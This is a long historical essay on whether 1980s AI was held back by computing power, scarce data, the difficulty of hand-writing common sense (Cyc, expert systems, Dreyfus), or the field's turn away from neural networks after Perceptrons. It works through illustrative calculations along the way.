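For one of the largest known training runs, that of xAI's language model Grok 4 in 2025, Epoch AI estimates 5 × 10²⁶ operations. All the world's general-purpose computers in 1986 could together execute 3 × 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López made that estimate in a 2011 article in *Science*, the text of which Leitl (2011), in *IBM's Watson on Jeopardy tonight*, posted to a mailing list. If one instruction performs one arithmetic operation, those computers would have needed

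5 × 10²⁶ / (3 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹² seconds,

or about 53,000 years. The total is generous, because 41% of the world's general-purpose computing power in 1986 was in calculators. Without them the run would take about 90,000 years. On the other hand, it leaves out the chips inside appliances and other equipment. Naik (2014), in notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts general-purpose machines at 40% of all computation in 1986. With the other 60% included, the time falls to about 21,000 years.

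Instructions and arithmetic operations are only roughly comparable. Many processors of 1986 had no circuits for multiplying numbers with decimal fractions and needed dozens of instructions to do it, so the true time would be longer. *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012) uses MIPS because it was the measure most often available for the period, not because it was the best one. Epoch AI's figure is also uncertain, since it relies largely on vague public statements by xAI. Even if the true time were a hundred times shorter, it would still be more than 500 years. The calculation also ignores the problem of getting millions of separate machines to work together, which Moravec could not solve even for 4,096 processors in one box.

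Smaller models and later years give a better idea of when such training became possible. Epoch AI estimates 3 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Using Hilbert and López's totals for later years, all the world's general-purpose computers would have needed:

| Model | In 1986 | In 1993 | In 2000 | In 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 32 years | 2 years | 12 days | 13 hours |
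| GPT-4 (2023) | 2,100 years | 140 years | 2 years | 36 days |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 53,000 years | 3,600 years | 55 years | 2.5 years |

If all the computers that existed in 1986 had begun training GPT-3 that year, they would have finished in 2018. However productive programmers had become, they could not have produced such a model in the 1980s. The table does not rule out that a much smaller program could converse well.

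Slow computers explain less about the years just before the breakthrough. Epoch AI suggests that most experiments between 2010 and 2018 were small compared with the machines already available, and that developers quickly made them bigger once they saw that larger networks gave better results. Growth then slowed because runs above about 10²² operations needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, but if it is right, part of the final delay occurred because researchers did not yet know that more computing would help.

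## Was there too little data to learn from?

A program that learns from examples needs enough of them to determine the value of every weight. With too few, it can get each example right by fitting accidental features, such as a smudge that happens to appear on every 7, and then fail on new cases. Builders of expert systems avoided this problem by getting their rules from interviews. Researchers who wanted programs to learn had to find data that a computer could read, but in the 1980s most of the world's recordings, texts and pictures were on paper, film, vinyl and videotape.

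### How much of the world's information was digital?

Hilbert and López, who estimated the world's computing power, also estimated how much all its storage could hold, from books and photographs to hard disks. Hilbert (2014), in *What Is the Content of the World's Technologically Mediated Information and Communication*, broke the totals down:

| Year | All storage (exabytes) | Digital share | Digital storage (exabytes) |
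|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 2.6 | About 1% | 0.03 |
| 1993 | 16 | 3% | 0.5 |
| 2000 | 54 | 25% | 14 |
| 2007 | 300 | 94% | 280 |

Digital storage grew roughly 10,000-fold in the 21 years after 1986. In 1986, almost all pictures were prints, negatives, x-rays or newspaper images, so anyone who wanted to train a vision program on them first had to scan them.

Text was in a better position. It took up only 0.25% of all storage in 1986, but 72% of it was already on computers, which comes to

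2.6 exabytes × 0.0025 × 0.72 ≈ 0.0047 exabytes,

or 4.7 million gigabytes. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), or roughly 225 billion words. Compressed as tightly as Hilbert assumes, that much text fills about 200 gigabytes. The disks and tapes of 1986 could have held it more than 20,000 times over.

This estimate greatly overstates what a researcher could have used. Hilbert measured storage capacity, including unused space, and counted every copy of the same file. His "text" includes all letters and numbers, so it covers payrolls and bank records as well as prose. He also had to guess what was on most disks from the kinds of traffic on computer networks. Nobody knows how much readable English computers held in 1986, and anyone who wanted some had to ask its owners for it.

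### How counting replaced rules in speech recognition

In 1971 a study group led by Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, recommended giving speech programs more knowledge. It listed six levels of knowledge, from the physics of sounds to the meaning of sentences. In *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, a 2014 review written with two colleagues, Reddy recalls that using the higher levels seemed likely to require major breakthroughs in AI. His group's program, Hearsay, had a separate module for each kind of knowledge. In 1976 he predicted a $20,000 machine for connected speech within ten years, but that proved too early.

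IBM started its own speech group in 1972, and only four of the first members knew anything about speech. Its director, Frederick Jelinek, came from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over noisy lines. He treated speech as such a message. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, describes the method, which works like this:

1. The program cuts the recording into hundredths of a second and labels each with the closest of 200 typical sounds.
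2. An acoustic model estimates how likely a speaker who said a given sentence would be to produce that string of labels.
3. A language model estimates how likely anyone is to say that sentence in the first place.
4. The program multiplies the two probabilities and looks for the sentence with the highest product.

In symbols, it looks for the words W that maximize

P(A | W) × P(W),

where A is the string of labels. Suppose somebody says "the price of oil", but the last sound fits "all" twice as well as "oil". In the training text, "oil" follows "price of" 15% of the time and "all" only 0.5%. "All" then scores 2 × 0.005 = 0.01 and "oil" scores 1 × 0.15 = 0.15, so the program writes "oil". It has no rule about grammar or markets.

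The acoustic model was a hidden Markov model, a chain of states that produce sounds with certain probabilities, where the next step depends only on the current state. The group trained it on recordings. For the language model they counted how often each word followed each pair of words in a large body of text. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows

5,000³ = 125 billion

triples, but a text of 100 million words contains at most 100 million of them, or less than 0.1%. A triple that never occurred would get a probability of zero, and the program would always mishear it. The group therefore mixed the counts for triples, pairs and single words:

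P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) = λ₃ × (triple frequency) + λ₂ × (pair frequency) + λ₁ × (word frequency),

with weights λ that add up to 1. If "price of herring" never appears in the text, "herring" still gets a small probability from appearing after "of" and from appearing at all.

There was also too little data on speech sounds. English has about 50 basic sounds, and each changes with the sounds before and after it. That makes about 50³ = 125,000 combinations, too many to estimate separately, so the group combined similar ones.

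Linguists knew that no language works like a Markov chain, and AI experts doubted that anything so simple could represent meaning. Reddy answers that the model is an approximation and assumes nothing about how language works. The IBM group kept expecting grammar to help. Stan Petrick, a linguist on loan to the group, promised to "just make a little grammar" but never did. Adding parts of speech to the language model did not improve it. More elaborate models helped somewhat, but Jelinek thought they were not worth the trouble, particularly once the Internet supplied enormous amounts of text.

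Until then, text was hard to find. Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, draws on work by the media scholar Xiaochang Li to describe how IBM gathered what it could. Its best source was a set of legal documents that the company had turned into 100 million machine-readable words to defend itself against antitrust charges.

By 1984 the system could transcribe sentences from a 5,000-word vocabulary if the speaker paused between words and had trained it on his or her own voice. Jelinek writes that it ran in nearly real time on a set of special processors, while Haigh writes that a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. Jelinek's account is probably more reliable because he led the project, but few university AI groups had either kind of equipment.

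### Shared recordings and common tests

DARPA stopped paying for speech research in the mid-1970s and began again around 1986. Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*, describe the new arrangement. Several teams worked on the same task with the same data, and a neutral body scored their programs regularly by rules fixed in advance. Each team then had to explain what it had changed and how much the change had helped, so the others could copy it. The main score was the word error rate:

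(wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words spoken.

One early collection, Resource Management, consisted of questions about naval ships, and another dealt with air travel. By early 1992, planners were preparing a much larger collection based on the *Wall Street Journal*, according to *DARPA February 1992 Pilot Corpus CSR "Dry Run" Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, 1992).

Carnegie Mellon's first Sphinx program, from 1987, recognized continuous speech from people it had not been trained on. Reddy says the key was training on more speech from many more speakers. Thousands of volunteers at the university made the recordings for Sphinx II, in return for pizza and ice cream, according to Moravec. Sphinx II had the highest accuracy in DARPA's 1992 evaluation.

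Most collections still belonged to whoever had made them. In 1987 Jelinek visited DARPA to ask for a large public body of American text and speech, and the official in charge agreed immediately. Jelinek didn't want IBM to keep it, because he expected the owners of texts to charge a rich company too much. The Linguistic Data Consortium opened at the University of Pennsylvania in 1992. Its members paid an annual fee and received every collection released that year. In 1993 two of the people involved wrote that "not even the largest companies can easily afford enough" data on their own.

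Error rates fell quickly on the harder tests that followed. In 1995 the best program got 27% of the words wrong in recordings of a radio business programme. In 1998 the best got 13.5% wrong on broadcast news, though the comparison is rough because the recordings were different. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, found that machines still often made more than ten times as many errors as people, even on clear speech read aloud in a quiet room.

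Some researchers thought that more recordings would not close this gap. In *Speculations on knowledge versus data in ASR*, Hermansky (1997) noted that radio and television offered almost unlimited transcribed speech, but argued that current recognizers were reaching their limits anyway. He wanted to put more knowledge back into them. Moore, in *There's No Data Like More Data*, also asked when there would be enough data, but observed that programs trained on large collections easily beat those built on phonetics or linguistics. The two views are compatible, because the statistical models of the 1990s learned more from examples than people could write down, but could not keep improving indefinitely on the same kind of example. After 2010, neural networks replaced part of these models and reduced errors significantly, helped by recordings and search queries from millions of users.

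### ImageNet and the Web

Computer vision researchers had small shared image collections in the 1990s, such as the digits in MNIST, but no very large one until 2009, when Fei-Fei Li's group, then at Princeton, published ImageNet. It had 3.2 million photographs sorted under about 5,200 nouns. The group searched the Web for pictures matching each noun and paid online workers to check what each picture showed.

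A yearly contest used part of the collection. In 2012, programs trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories and then had five guesses at the category of each new picture. The neural network AlexNet missed 15.3% of them, while the best rival missed 26.2%. All the contestants had the same photographs, so data alone cannot explain AlexNet's lead, but AlexNet was large enough to need a collection of that size. Karpathy's rebuilt version of the 1989 digit reader also made fewer errors when it was trained on more images.

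ImageNet was built by downloading photographs from the web and paying online workers to label them. Nobody could have done this in 1986, when photographs were in albums and archives and there was no online workforce. A government could have paid people to scan and sort a million prints, but few computers could have stored the scans.

### Could researchers have collected more?

Speech and language researchers could probably have collected much more data in the early 1980s if they had wanted it. In 1987 IBM paid the University of Lancaster to mark the grammar of a large collection of English sentences. IBM accepted lower quality to get more sentences because it expected the mistakes to cancel out. Jelinek recalls that local housewives did the work, supervised by a high-school dropout. Neither this work nor the recording sessions at Carnegie Mellon required a new invention. Most AI researchers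 of the time preferred knowledge written by hand, so they had little reason to pay for examples.

The quantities that later programs needed were another matter. Albert Tangora, the champion typist after whom IBM named its recognizer, once typed 8,840 correct words in an hour. At that rate, for 2,000 hours a year, typing 225 billion words would have taken

225,000,000,000 / (8,840 × 2,000) ≈ 12,700 years.

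Typists half as fast would have needed about 25,000 working years. At $20,000 a year each, they would have cost about $500 million, two and a half times as much as the 2,000 person-years that Lenat wanted for Cyc. Enough text existed, since the total amounts to some 2 million books of ordinary length. A determined government could have afforded to have it typed, but in 1985 nobody had evidence that this would be worth the money.

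Whether computers could have used more data depends on the method. Counting word triples is cheap. If each word takes 1,000 instructions, a 1-MIPS machine can get through IBM's 100 million words in

100,000,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 100,000 seconds,

or 28 hours, although it would also need somewhere to keep the counts. Speech takes little space once a program has reduced it to labels. At 100 labels a second and one byte per label, 100 hours of recordings fill only 36 megabytes. That was more than the memory of a medium-sized computer in 1980, which held about one megabyte, but a program could read it from tape. Training the models and searching for the best sentence took far more work than counting. Even so, a group with a mainframe could have used larger collections than most speech researchers had.

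Slow computers limited how much data neural networks of the time could use. With seven times as many images, the 1989 digit-reading network would have needed about three weeks of training on its workstation, or three months if it saw each image 100 times, as Karpathy's version did. This fits Moravec's view that learning programs needed faster machines than hand-written ones. Even with more data, most researchers who wrote rules would have needed faster machines to use learning programs.

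For open-ended conversation, computing power was a tighter limit than data. A government that started in 1985 with 25,000 typists could have had GPT-3's training text ready by 1986. Training GPT-3 on that text would then have taken all the world's general-purpose computers 32 years.

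## Was intelligence harder to write down than researchers thought?

To program intelligence by hand, somebody has to say exactly what an intelligent person knows and does. Many researchers of the 1980s expected this to be a large but straightforward job. If they were wrong, faster computers and more programmers could not have made their forecasts come true, because nobody could have told the programmers what to write.

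Researchers in the 1980s already knew from the failure of the early forecasts that general intelligence was hard. As Muehlhauser recounts, Danny Hillis, who later founded Thinking Machines, saw "explosive growth" when he visited MIT's AI laboratory as a student in 1974. By the time he joined it a few years later, the early methods were failing on larger problems. "The simple demonstrations turned out to be just that," he recalled. Expert systems were partly a response to these failures. Their builders kept to narrow subjects, but they misjudged how far an expert's knowledge can be separated from what everybody knows.

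### Too many chains of reasoning

Even a program that has all the right facts must find the relevant ones. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985), the published plan for Lenat's project, discusses two sentences suggested by John McCarthy: Napoleon died on St Helena, and Wellington was saddened. A human reader assumes that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news, but a program has to work this out from rules, such as that people react only to events they know about and that news of famous people reaches their rivals.

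Suppose the explanation takes five steps and 20 rules could apply at each. The number of possible chains is

20⁵ = 3.2 million,

and nearly all of them lead nowhere. A program that tries 1,000 chains a second needs 53 minutes. Now suppose its builders teach it more about the world, so that 200 rules could apply at each step. There are then 320 billion chains, and trying them all takes ten years. This is the combinatorial explosion that had defeated earlier programs outside their toy worlds. The knowledge that was supposed to make a program more intelligent also gave it more to search through.

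Faster computers help surprisingly little. With 20 choices at each step, a machine 1,000 times as fast can look only 2.3 steps further ahead in the same time.

Programmers can add rules about which rules to try first, but they have to write those too. The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram thinks that Doug Lenat at first saw finding the right inferences as the main problem (*Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, 2023). Lenat's program, Cyc, eventually had more than 1,000 specialized reasoning procedures. In 2010 its builders switched off the most general one because the system ran faster without it.

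### What experts could not say

Knowledge engineers often ran into trouble before they had any rules to search, a problem they called the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. According to *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023), getting reliable knowledge out of experts was hard and could take years or even decades.

One reason is that people have skills they cannot describe. Suppose an engineer asks a postal clerk how to recognize a handwritten 7. The clerk might say that it has one stroke across the top and another slanting down from the right. That rule rejects a 7 with a curved top and accepts some badly written 9s. The clerk reads all of these correctly but cannot say how.

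In 1988 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued that people put some knowledge into words to share it, but that individual skill and intuition may have no verbal form. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) summarizes his argument. If he was right, interviewing an experienced doctor would capture textbook medical knowledge better than the doctor's sense that a patient looks seriously ill.

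Even knowledge that people can state is often less precise than it seems. When Lenat and colleagues tried to enter the fact that grebes, a kind of water bird, have small wings, they found six things it could mean. The wings might be short in centimetres, for instance, or shorter than those of most water birds, or short compared with the rest of the grebe. The intended meaning was that a grebe's wings are smaller relative to its body than those of other water birds, but most readers would never notice the ambiguity.

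### A car with measles

Researchers called expert systems brittle because they could perform well on their own subject and fail absurdly just outside it. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later account of Cyc, gives the example of a program that diagnoses skin diseases. If a user describes a rusty car with reddish spots, the program may diagnose measles, because it has no rule that inanimate objects do not get diseases. Adding that rule prevents this mistake, but the program may still diagnose measles in a child who has been playing with red paint. Each new rule covers only cases that somebody has thought of, and brittle programs fail on the others.

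Expert systems lack common sense, the knowledge that people assume everyone has and that no expert would think to mention in an interview. Lenat (1995) gives some examples in *CYC*, a progress report on his project. People have to be awake to eat. You can usually see a person's nose but not their heart. Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

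A long list of facts would not be enough either. In 1988 the computer scientist Hector Levesque asked whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. People answer immediately, although they have never seen a crocodile try or been told the answer. They must be combining what they know about crocodiles and fences. According to Chauvet, Levesque doubted that everyday thinking could rest on logic, because logical reasoning takes so much computation.

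Brittleness matters less when a problem is closed off from the rest of the world. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes in the 2000s. Adam stored its biological knowledge and competing hypotheses as statements in logic, chose and ran experiments to decide between the hypotheses, and made discoveries. King led the project, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but he plausibly argues that it was feasible because a program working on one scientific problem does not need to know about vegetables or politics. A doctor or lawyer does, because patients and clients may bring up anything.

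### Easy for people, hard for programs

In 1988 Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

A chess program receives the position as a list of pieces and squares, but a robot that has to pick up a cup receives an image. Even a small image, 500 points wide and 500 high, consists of 250,000 brightness values, and moving a lamp changes most of them even though the cup is the same. The programmer must specify which patterns of numbers mean "cup". Marvin Minsky wrote that "we're least aware of what our minds do best," and people see cups without noticing how they do it, so introspection doesn't help the programmer find those patterns.

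Moravec's explanation was evolution. As Mitchell quotes him, the sensory and motor parts of the brain contain a billion years of experience, while deliberate reasoning is "the thinnest veneer of human thought". Symbolic AI concentrated on reasoning. Herbert Simon said that everything of interest in cognition happens above 100 milliseconds, the time it takes to recognize your mother. Expert systems left perception to their users. A program about oil spills could reason about an oily sheen, but a person had to look at the water and type in what they saw.

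The paradox explains why robots and vision programs disappointed people who had watched computers play chess. It is less useful for predicting what will come next, because how easy a task is for machines depends on the methods people have for programming them. In 2021 Mitchell still listed conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and ChatGPT appeared the following year. She listed translation among the tasks that had turned out to be relatively easy. According to a history quoted by Muehlhauser, translation had looked so hopeless in the 1960s that the American government cancelled all its funding for it.

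### Cyc, the largest test

Lenat thought he could solve both brittleness and the bottleneck by writing down enough common sense by hand for a program to learn the rest by reading. His earlier programs had made discoveries in mathematics but stopped making them once they had exhausted their starting rules. He concluded that programs can learn only what is close to the knowledge they already have, so a program that starts with almost none can learn very little. Similarly, a program cannot understand a text unless it already has most of the knowledge the author took for granted.

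Lenat and colleagues thought that AI had understood the necessary techniques for years and that "no one has sat down and done it." They planned to work through a one-volume encyclopedia:

| Period | Work | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|
| To 1988 | 400 articles, each of a different type | The researchers |
| 1988–93 | The other 30,000 or so | 10 to 50 lightly trained staff |
| Mid- to late 1990s | More detailed knowledge and commercial products | Not specified |

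The later articles would be quick because staff could copy a similar one and change the details, turning an entry on pewter into one on another alloy. Most articles had one paragraph, and they allowed a day for each. At 200 working days a year, that comes to

30,000 / 200 = 150 person-years.

One of the first articles was about coke, the fuel, and had three short sentences. The researchers first entered what it said, for example that coke is hard, grey and mostly carbon. They moved each fact up to the most general concept it applied to, so they would not have to enter it again for other fuels. Then they wrote down what the author had assumed readers knew: that burning a fuel uses it up, that an industrial process has a beginning and an end, and that its products are worth more than its ingredients. Finally, they made up questions a reader of the article should be able to answer and added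 whatever Cyc needed to answer them. They were surprised by how much of this common sense concerned economics and human motives.

They said in advance what would count as failure. In the autumn of 1985, an average article needed dozens of new common-sense entries. They expected the number to fall to about one for every ten articles after the first few thousand. If it did not fall, common sense might have no manageable limit. They wrote that they would have to rethink the whole project if they could not represent every type of article within a few years.

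Sources disagree about when Cyc began and how large it was. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, says that it began in 1983 and that MCC, a research consortium of American companies, gave it 400 researchers and more than $500 million. Lenat dates the start to 1984, as does his obituary from AAAI, the field's professional society. Lenat put the total effort by 1995 at about 100 person-years. A staff of 400 would have done that much work in three months, and $500 million would come to $5 million per person-year, so Haigh's figures probably describe the whole consortium.

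Liu's *Cyc*, a critical history of the project, reports that the project used $200 million and 2,000 person-years in its first 40 years and produced 30 million rules. That is $100,000 per person-year, which is much more plausible. Liu's totals also cast doubt on Haigh's statement that Lenat originally estimated 2,000 person-years, because the 1985 plan allowed 150 for entering the encyclopedia and the project eventually used 2,000.

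By 1995 Cyc contained about a million hand-written rules and 100,000 concepts, reaching the size Lenat had considered critical. He had expected that many rules to let it start learning by reading in the mid-1990s, and he wrote that his hopes for the next ten years were "very high". But people were still adding rules decades later.

The totals also make it possible to check whether knowledge made it easier to add more knowledge. Up to 1995, the project produced about 10,000 rules per person-year. From then on it produced

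(30 million − 1 million) / (2,000 − 100) ≈ 15,000,

or about half as many again. If productivity had doubled every two years, as Hayes-Roth thought it did in knowledge engineering, it would have grown about 16,000-fold between 1995 and 2023. The comparison is rough, because the later rules may have been simpler and some of the later effort went into products. But it shows no sign of the acceleration on which the plan depended.

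Cyc did do useful work. A 1995 prototype could find errors in a personnel database, such as an employee listed as hired before birth. By 2016 Lenat considered Cyc essentially finished. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project to find patients for medical studies at the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital. Doctors could ask in English for patients who had bacteria after a given heart procedure, and the system was meant to explain its choices step by step. The CIA and the bank Goldman Sachs were also clients, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*.

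Narrower programs also do these kinds of jobs. Liu found no evidence that Cyc had general intelligence, though its makers' secrecy makes that hard to judge. Haigh suggests that Lenat's vision failed partly because a single consistent knowledge base proved impossible. That cannot be the whole reason, because Lenat had given up on a single consistent set of rules by 1995. By then, Cyc divided its knowledge into hundreds of contexts, and a rule could be true in one and false in another, so that vampires could exist in the context of a novel but not in that of a hospital.

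Cyc is strong evidence that writing down common sense by hand was much harder than its builders expected, but it is only one project, with one leader and one approach. A better-designed project might have gone further, though nobody has built one in 40 years.

### The critics

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had predicted trouble of this kind in 1965, in a paper called *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He had noticed that AI projects tended to start with a dramatic success and then run into unexpected difficulties. He thought this happened because researchers wrongly assumed people think by the same elementary steps as a computer. Chauvet's summary of the paper lists four abilities that Dreyfus thought human pattern recognition depends on, none of which looks like following a rule: telling essential features from inessential ones, using cues at the edge of awareness, taking account of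 context, and seeing an individual as typical of its kind.

Muehlhauser considers this the most substantive criticism of AI's early years and guesses that he would have found it persuasive at the time. Its explanation of why hand-written programs would struggle has held up well. The program that misdiagnosed the rusty car, for example, failed to take context into account.

Dreyfus was less successful at predicting what computers would never do. He said that chess, Go, translation and the recognition of distorted patterns were beyond existing kinds of computer, but digital computers now do all of these well. He quoted Claude Shannon's guess that in a suitable machine, single parts "do not carry out simple, easily described functions". That describes the weights in a trained neural network fairly well, but the network runs as a program on ordinary chips. Dreyfus came closer to recognizing this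 possibility in 1988, when he and his brother Stuart defended the thinking behind neural networks against symbolic AI.

Terry Winograd, who had written the blocks program SHRDLU, became a critic too. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores argued that language makes sense only against a background of shared life that nobody can fully spell out. In one of their examples, someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator. "Yes, in the cells of the eggplant" is true but useless to someone who is thirsty. A programmer could add a rule that "water" means drinking water, but the rule would fail if the person were checking for damp.

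The argument explains why no one could ever finish writing the rules for conversation. Winograd and Flores went further and concluded that computers could not understand language at all. People still dispute whether today's models really understand it, but the models seldom make the eggplant mistake.

Two of Mitchell's four fallacies, the first-step fallacy and wishful mnemonics, are about how people judge progress. The other two are about the task itself. One is the belief that what is easy for people is easy for machines, which Moravec's paradox contradicts. The other is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell cites research suggesting that the body shapes even abstract thought, and that reason may not be separable from emotion and social life. If so, a program without a body should lack something essential.

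The results since 2021 count against the strong form of this claim. The OpenAI models that proved the local smoothing conjecture in 2026 had no bodies, but they learned from text written by people with bodies, so they may have picked up the results of physical experience second-hand. A weaker claim, that machines without physical experience will lag in physical work, has held up better. King, who is very optimistic about AI in science, wrote in 2026 that human scientists remain superior in "physical grounding, flexibility, tacit experimental understanding" and social intelligence.

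### Common sense that nobody wrote down

In 1985 Lenat and colleagues dismissed the idea of simply giving a computer an encyclopedia, because AI could get practically nothing out of raw text. That was true at the time, but today's language models got most of their common sense from raw text.

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a passage and correcting its weights when it is wrong. In an example from Lenat, Mary pours water into a kettle, and when it whistles she pours the water into her cup. To translate this into Japanese, which uses different words for hot and cold water, a program has to know that the water is now hot. Few texts state that a whistling kettle contains boiling water. But in many stories people blow on their tea or burn their tongues after a kettle whistles, and a model predicts those words better if its weights reflect the connection between whistling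 and heat. Dhar reports a conjecture by the AI researcher Samuel Bowman that predicting text happened to be just difficult enough to force models to learn a great deal about the world.

Lenat had considered statistical methods and rejected them. He compared "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" with "The police arrested the demonstrators because they advocated violence." "They" means the police in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second. He wrote that word frequencies could not determine the meaning in such cases. This was true of IBM's speech models, which looked only at the two preceding words. A Transformer compares all the words in a passage, so it can connect "feared" with the police and "advocated" with the demonstrators.

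Models learned this gradually. In July 2023, Dhar asked ChatGPT about a trophy that would not fit into a suitcase because "it" was too small. ChatGPT answered that "it" meant the trophy instead of the suitcase, and Dhar concluded that machines could not yet match people in common sense. The best models now routinely handle sentences like this without hand-written rules.

This is the best evidence that much of the difficulty lay in writing intelligence down by hand. Computers could acquire common sense without anyone having a theory of it. Lenat was right that intelligent programs need a vast amount of everyday knowledge, but he mistakenly thought that people would have to state the first million pieces of it.

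But learning avoided the difficulty only by using far more computing power and text than anyone had in the 1980s. Learned programs can also be brittle, even without hand-written rules, because networks sometimes pick up accidental patterns, which Mitchell calls shortcuts, in their training data.

Written logic still has uses, partly because an explicit chain of rules is easier to check than the output of a neural network. King argues that machines doing science will have to combine neural networks with logic and formal records, partly because a proof system can verify each step of a deduction. Towards the end of his life, Lenat similarly proposed combining language models with a common-sense engine like Cyc.

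These models have a good deal of common sense, but no one has managed to turn their knowledge into rules. In an expert system, a specialist can find the rule about measles and change it. In a neural network, as Dhar explains, the same knowledge is spread across a huge number of weights, and researchers do not fully understand how it is organized.

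## Did the field choose the wrong research?

Computers eventually acquired common sense by learning from examples, an approach that most AI researchers had abandoned by 1970. This suggests that the field should have been training neural networks during the decades it spent writing rules. The early history partly supports this, because the case against neural networks in 1969 was much weaker than people thought. But researchers returned to neural networks in the 1980s, and the greatest successes still took more than 20 years to arrive.

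### What *Perceptrons* proved

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt used American military money to build the Mark I Perceptron, a hardware neural network that learned to recognize images. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, a 400-pixel camera fed 512 adjustable weights, which drove eight outputs. At first, Rosenblatt was as prominent as Minsky, McCarthy, Simon and Newell.

In 1969 Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such networks can do. Its best-known results concern networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. Take the oil-spill unit again, with x₁ for the sheen and x₂ for the smell, and suppose it should call an inspector whenever the two signs disagree. If its threshold is 0.5, the weights must satisfy

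w₁ > 0.5, w₂ > 0.5 and w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0.5.

The first two conditions make the sum greater than 1, so no weights can meet all three. Changing the threshold doesn't help. *One AI or Many?* (Papert, 1988) gives an example from vision: a small one-layer network can tell triangles from squares, but only a very large one can learn to tell whether a picture shows one connected object or several.

A second layer solves the problem of the two signs. One middle unit switches on if x₁ + x₂ is more than 0.5, which means at least one sign is present. Another switches on if the sum is more than 1.5, which means both are. The output unit subtracts the second from the first, so it calls the inspector only when there is exactly one sign. Training the middle units is harder, because the examples give the correct final answer but not the correct output for each middle unit.

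The book's proofs did not cover these larger networks, about which Minsky and Papert had only a pessimistic hunch. Olazaran (1991) found in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that researchers nevertheless took the book to show the whole approach was worthless. H. D. Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, objected in 1970 that the potential of perceptrons was "still mostly unexplored", though he admitted that work on four-layer networks had been difficult.

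Papert conceded in 1988 that there was "some hostility" behind the research in *Perceptrons*, because he and Minsky thought neural networks were diverting money and effort into misleading applications. But he said that more than half the book was about surprising things perceptrons could do. He blamed the reaction on a habit of looking for one mechanism behind all intelligence, which led people to treat a study of some networks as a judgment on all of them. Neural networks were popular again by then, so he had a reason to play down his part. Minsky had been blunter in 1981, when he told an interviewer that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons, "but our book put a stop to those." He thought the book had solved all the easy problems and left nothing for students to do.

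### How symbolic AI became the standard approach

*Perceptrons* (1969) cannot have been the main cause of the switch to symbolic AI, because much of the switch happened before the book was published. Allen Newell considered the switch essentially complete by 1965. Olazaran also dates the crisis in neural network research to the mid-1960s and thinks the book gave the final push.

Access to computers played a large part in the field's choice of symbolic AI over neural networks. DARPA-funded symbolic AI researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford controlled most of the access to digital machines. Early neural networks were closer to analog computers, which represent numbers as continuous voltages. Analog computers lost most of their customers to digital machines around 1965. A digital computer could simulate a neural network, but only one step at a time, and many people thought this was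 a poor use of a scarce machine.

After neural networks lost support, Newell and Simon in 1976 cited the lack of any competing account of intelligence as evidence for the symbolic one. Textbooks then passed the preference for symbolic AI on to students. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, counts seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. All eight authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford, and Minsky had supervised three of their doctorates. Patrick Winston's popular textbook left out neural networks, which now dominate his specialties, machine learning and computer vision.

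Olazaran assumes that evidence alone never settles a scientific dispute and that the winning side looks superior because it has won. His method helps him show that *Perceptrons* didn't justify abandoning all neural networks, but not that abandoning them was a mistake, because it sets aside which approach worked better at the time. He later argued in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) that the usual story of a decisive disproof grew out of symbolic AI's rise and helped to justify it.

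The neural network pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber rejects the usual story for a different reason. In *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022), he writes that Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa trained networks with many layers in Ukraine in 1965, and that Shun-Ichi Amari and a student trained middle units in Japan soon afterwards. If so, researchers had a solution to the problem of the middle units before the book appeared. Schmidhuber campaigns for neglected researchers, including himself, to get more credit, and he acknowledges the apparent conflict of interest.

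His account also weakens the charge against American AI. If prejudice at MIT and Stanford had been the main obstacle, researchers in countries where this work continued should have pulled ahead. Ivakhnenko's group had an eight-layer network by 1971, but nobody there built a machine that could see or converse. Schmidhuber says that computing in Amari's day cost billions of times more than it does now.

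### The revival of the 1980s

Neural networks became popular again after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper in *Nature* in 1986 on backpropagation, a method for training networks with middle layers. It works out how much each weight contributed to an error by multiplying the effects along the path from that weight to the output. Suppose that raising a weight slightly raises a middle unit's output by 0.2 times as much, and that raising the middle unit's output raises the final answer by 0.5 times as much. The weight's effect on the answer is then

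0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

If several paths lead to the output, the method adds up their effects. The units must respond smoothly, because if a unit jumps from off to on, the method cannot determine which small change to a weight would help.

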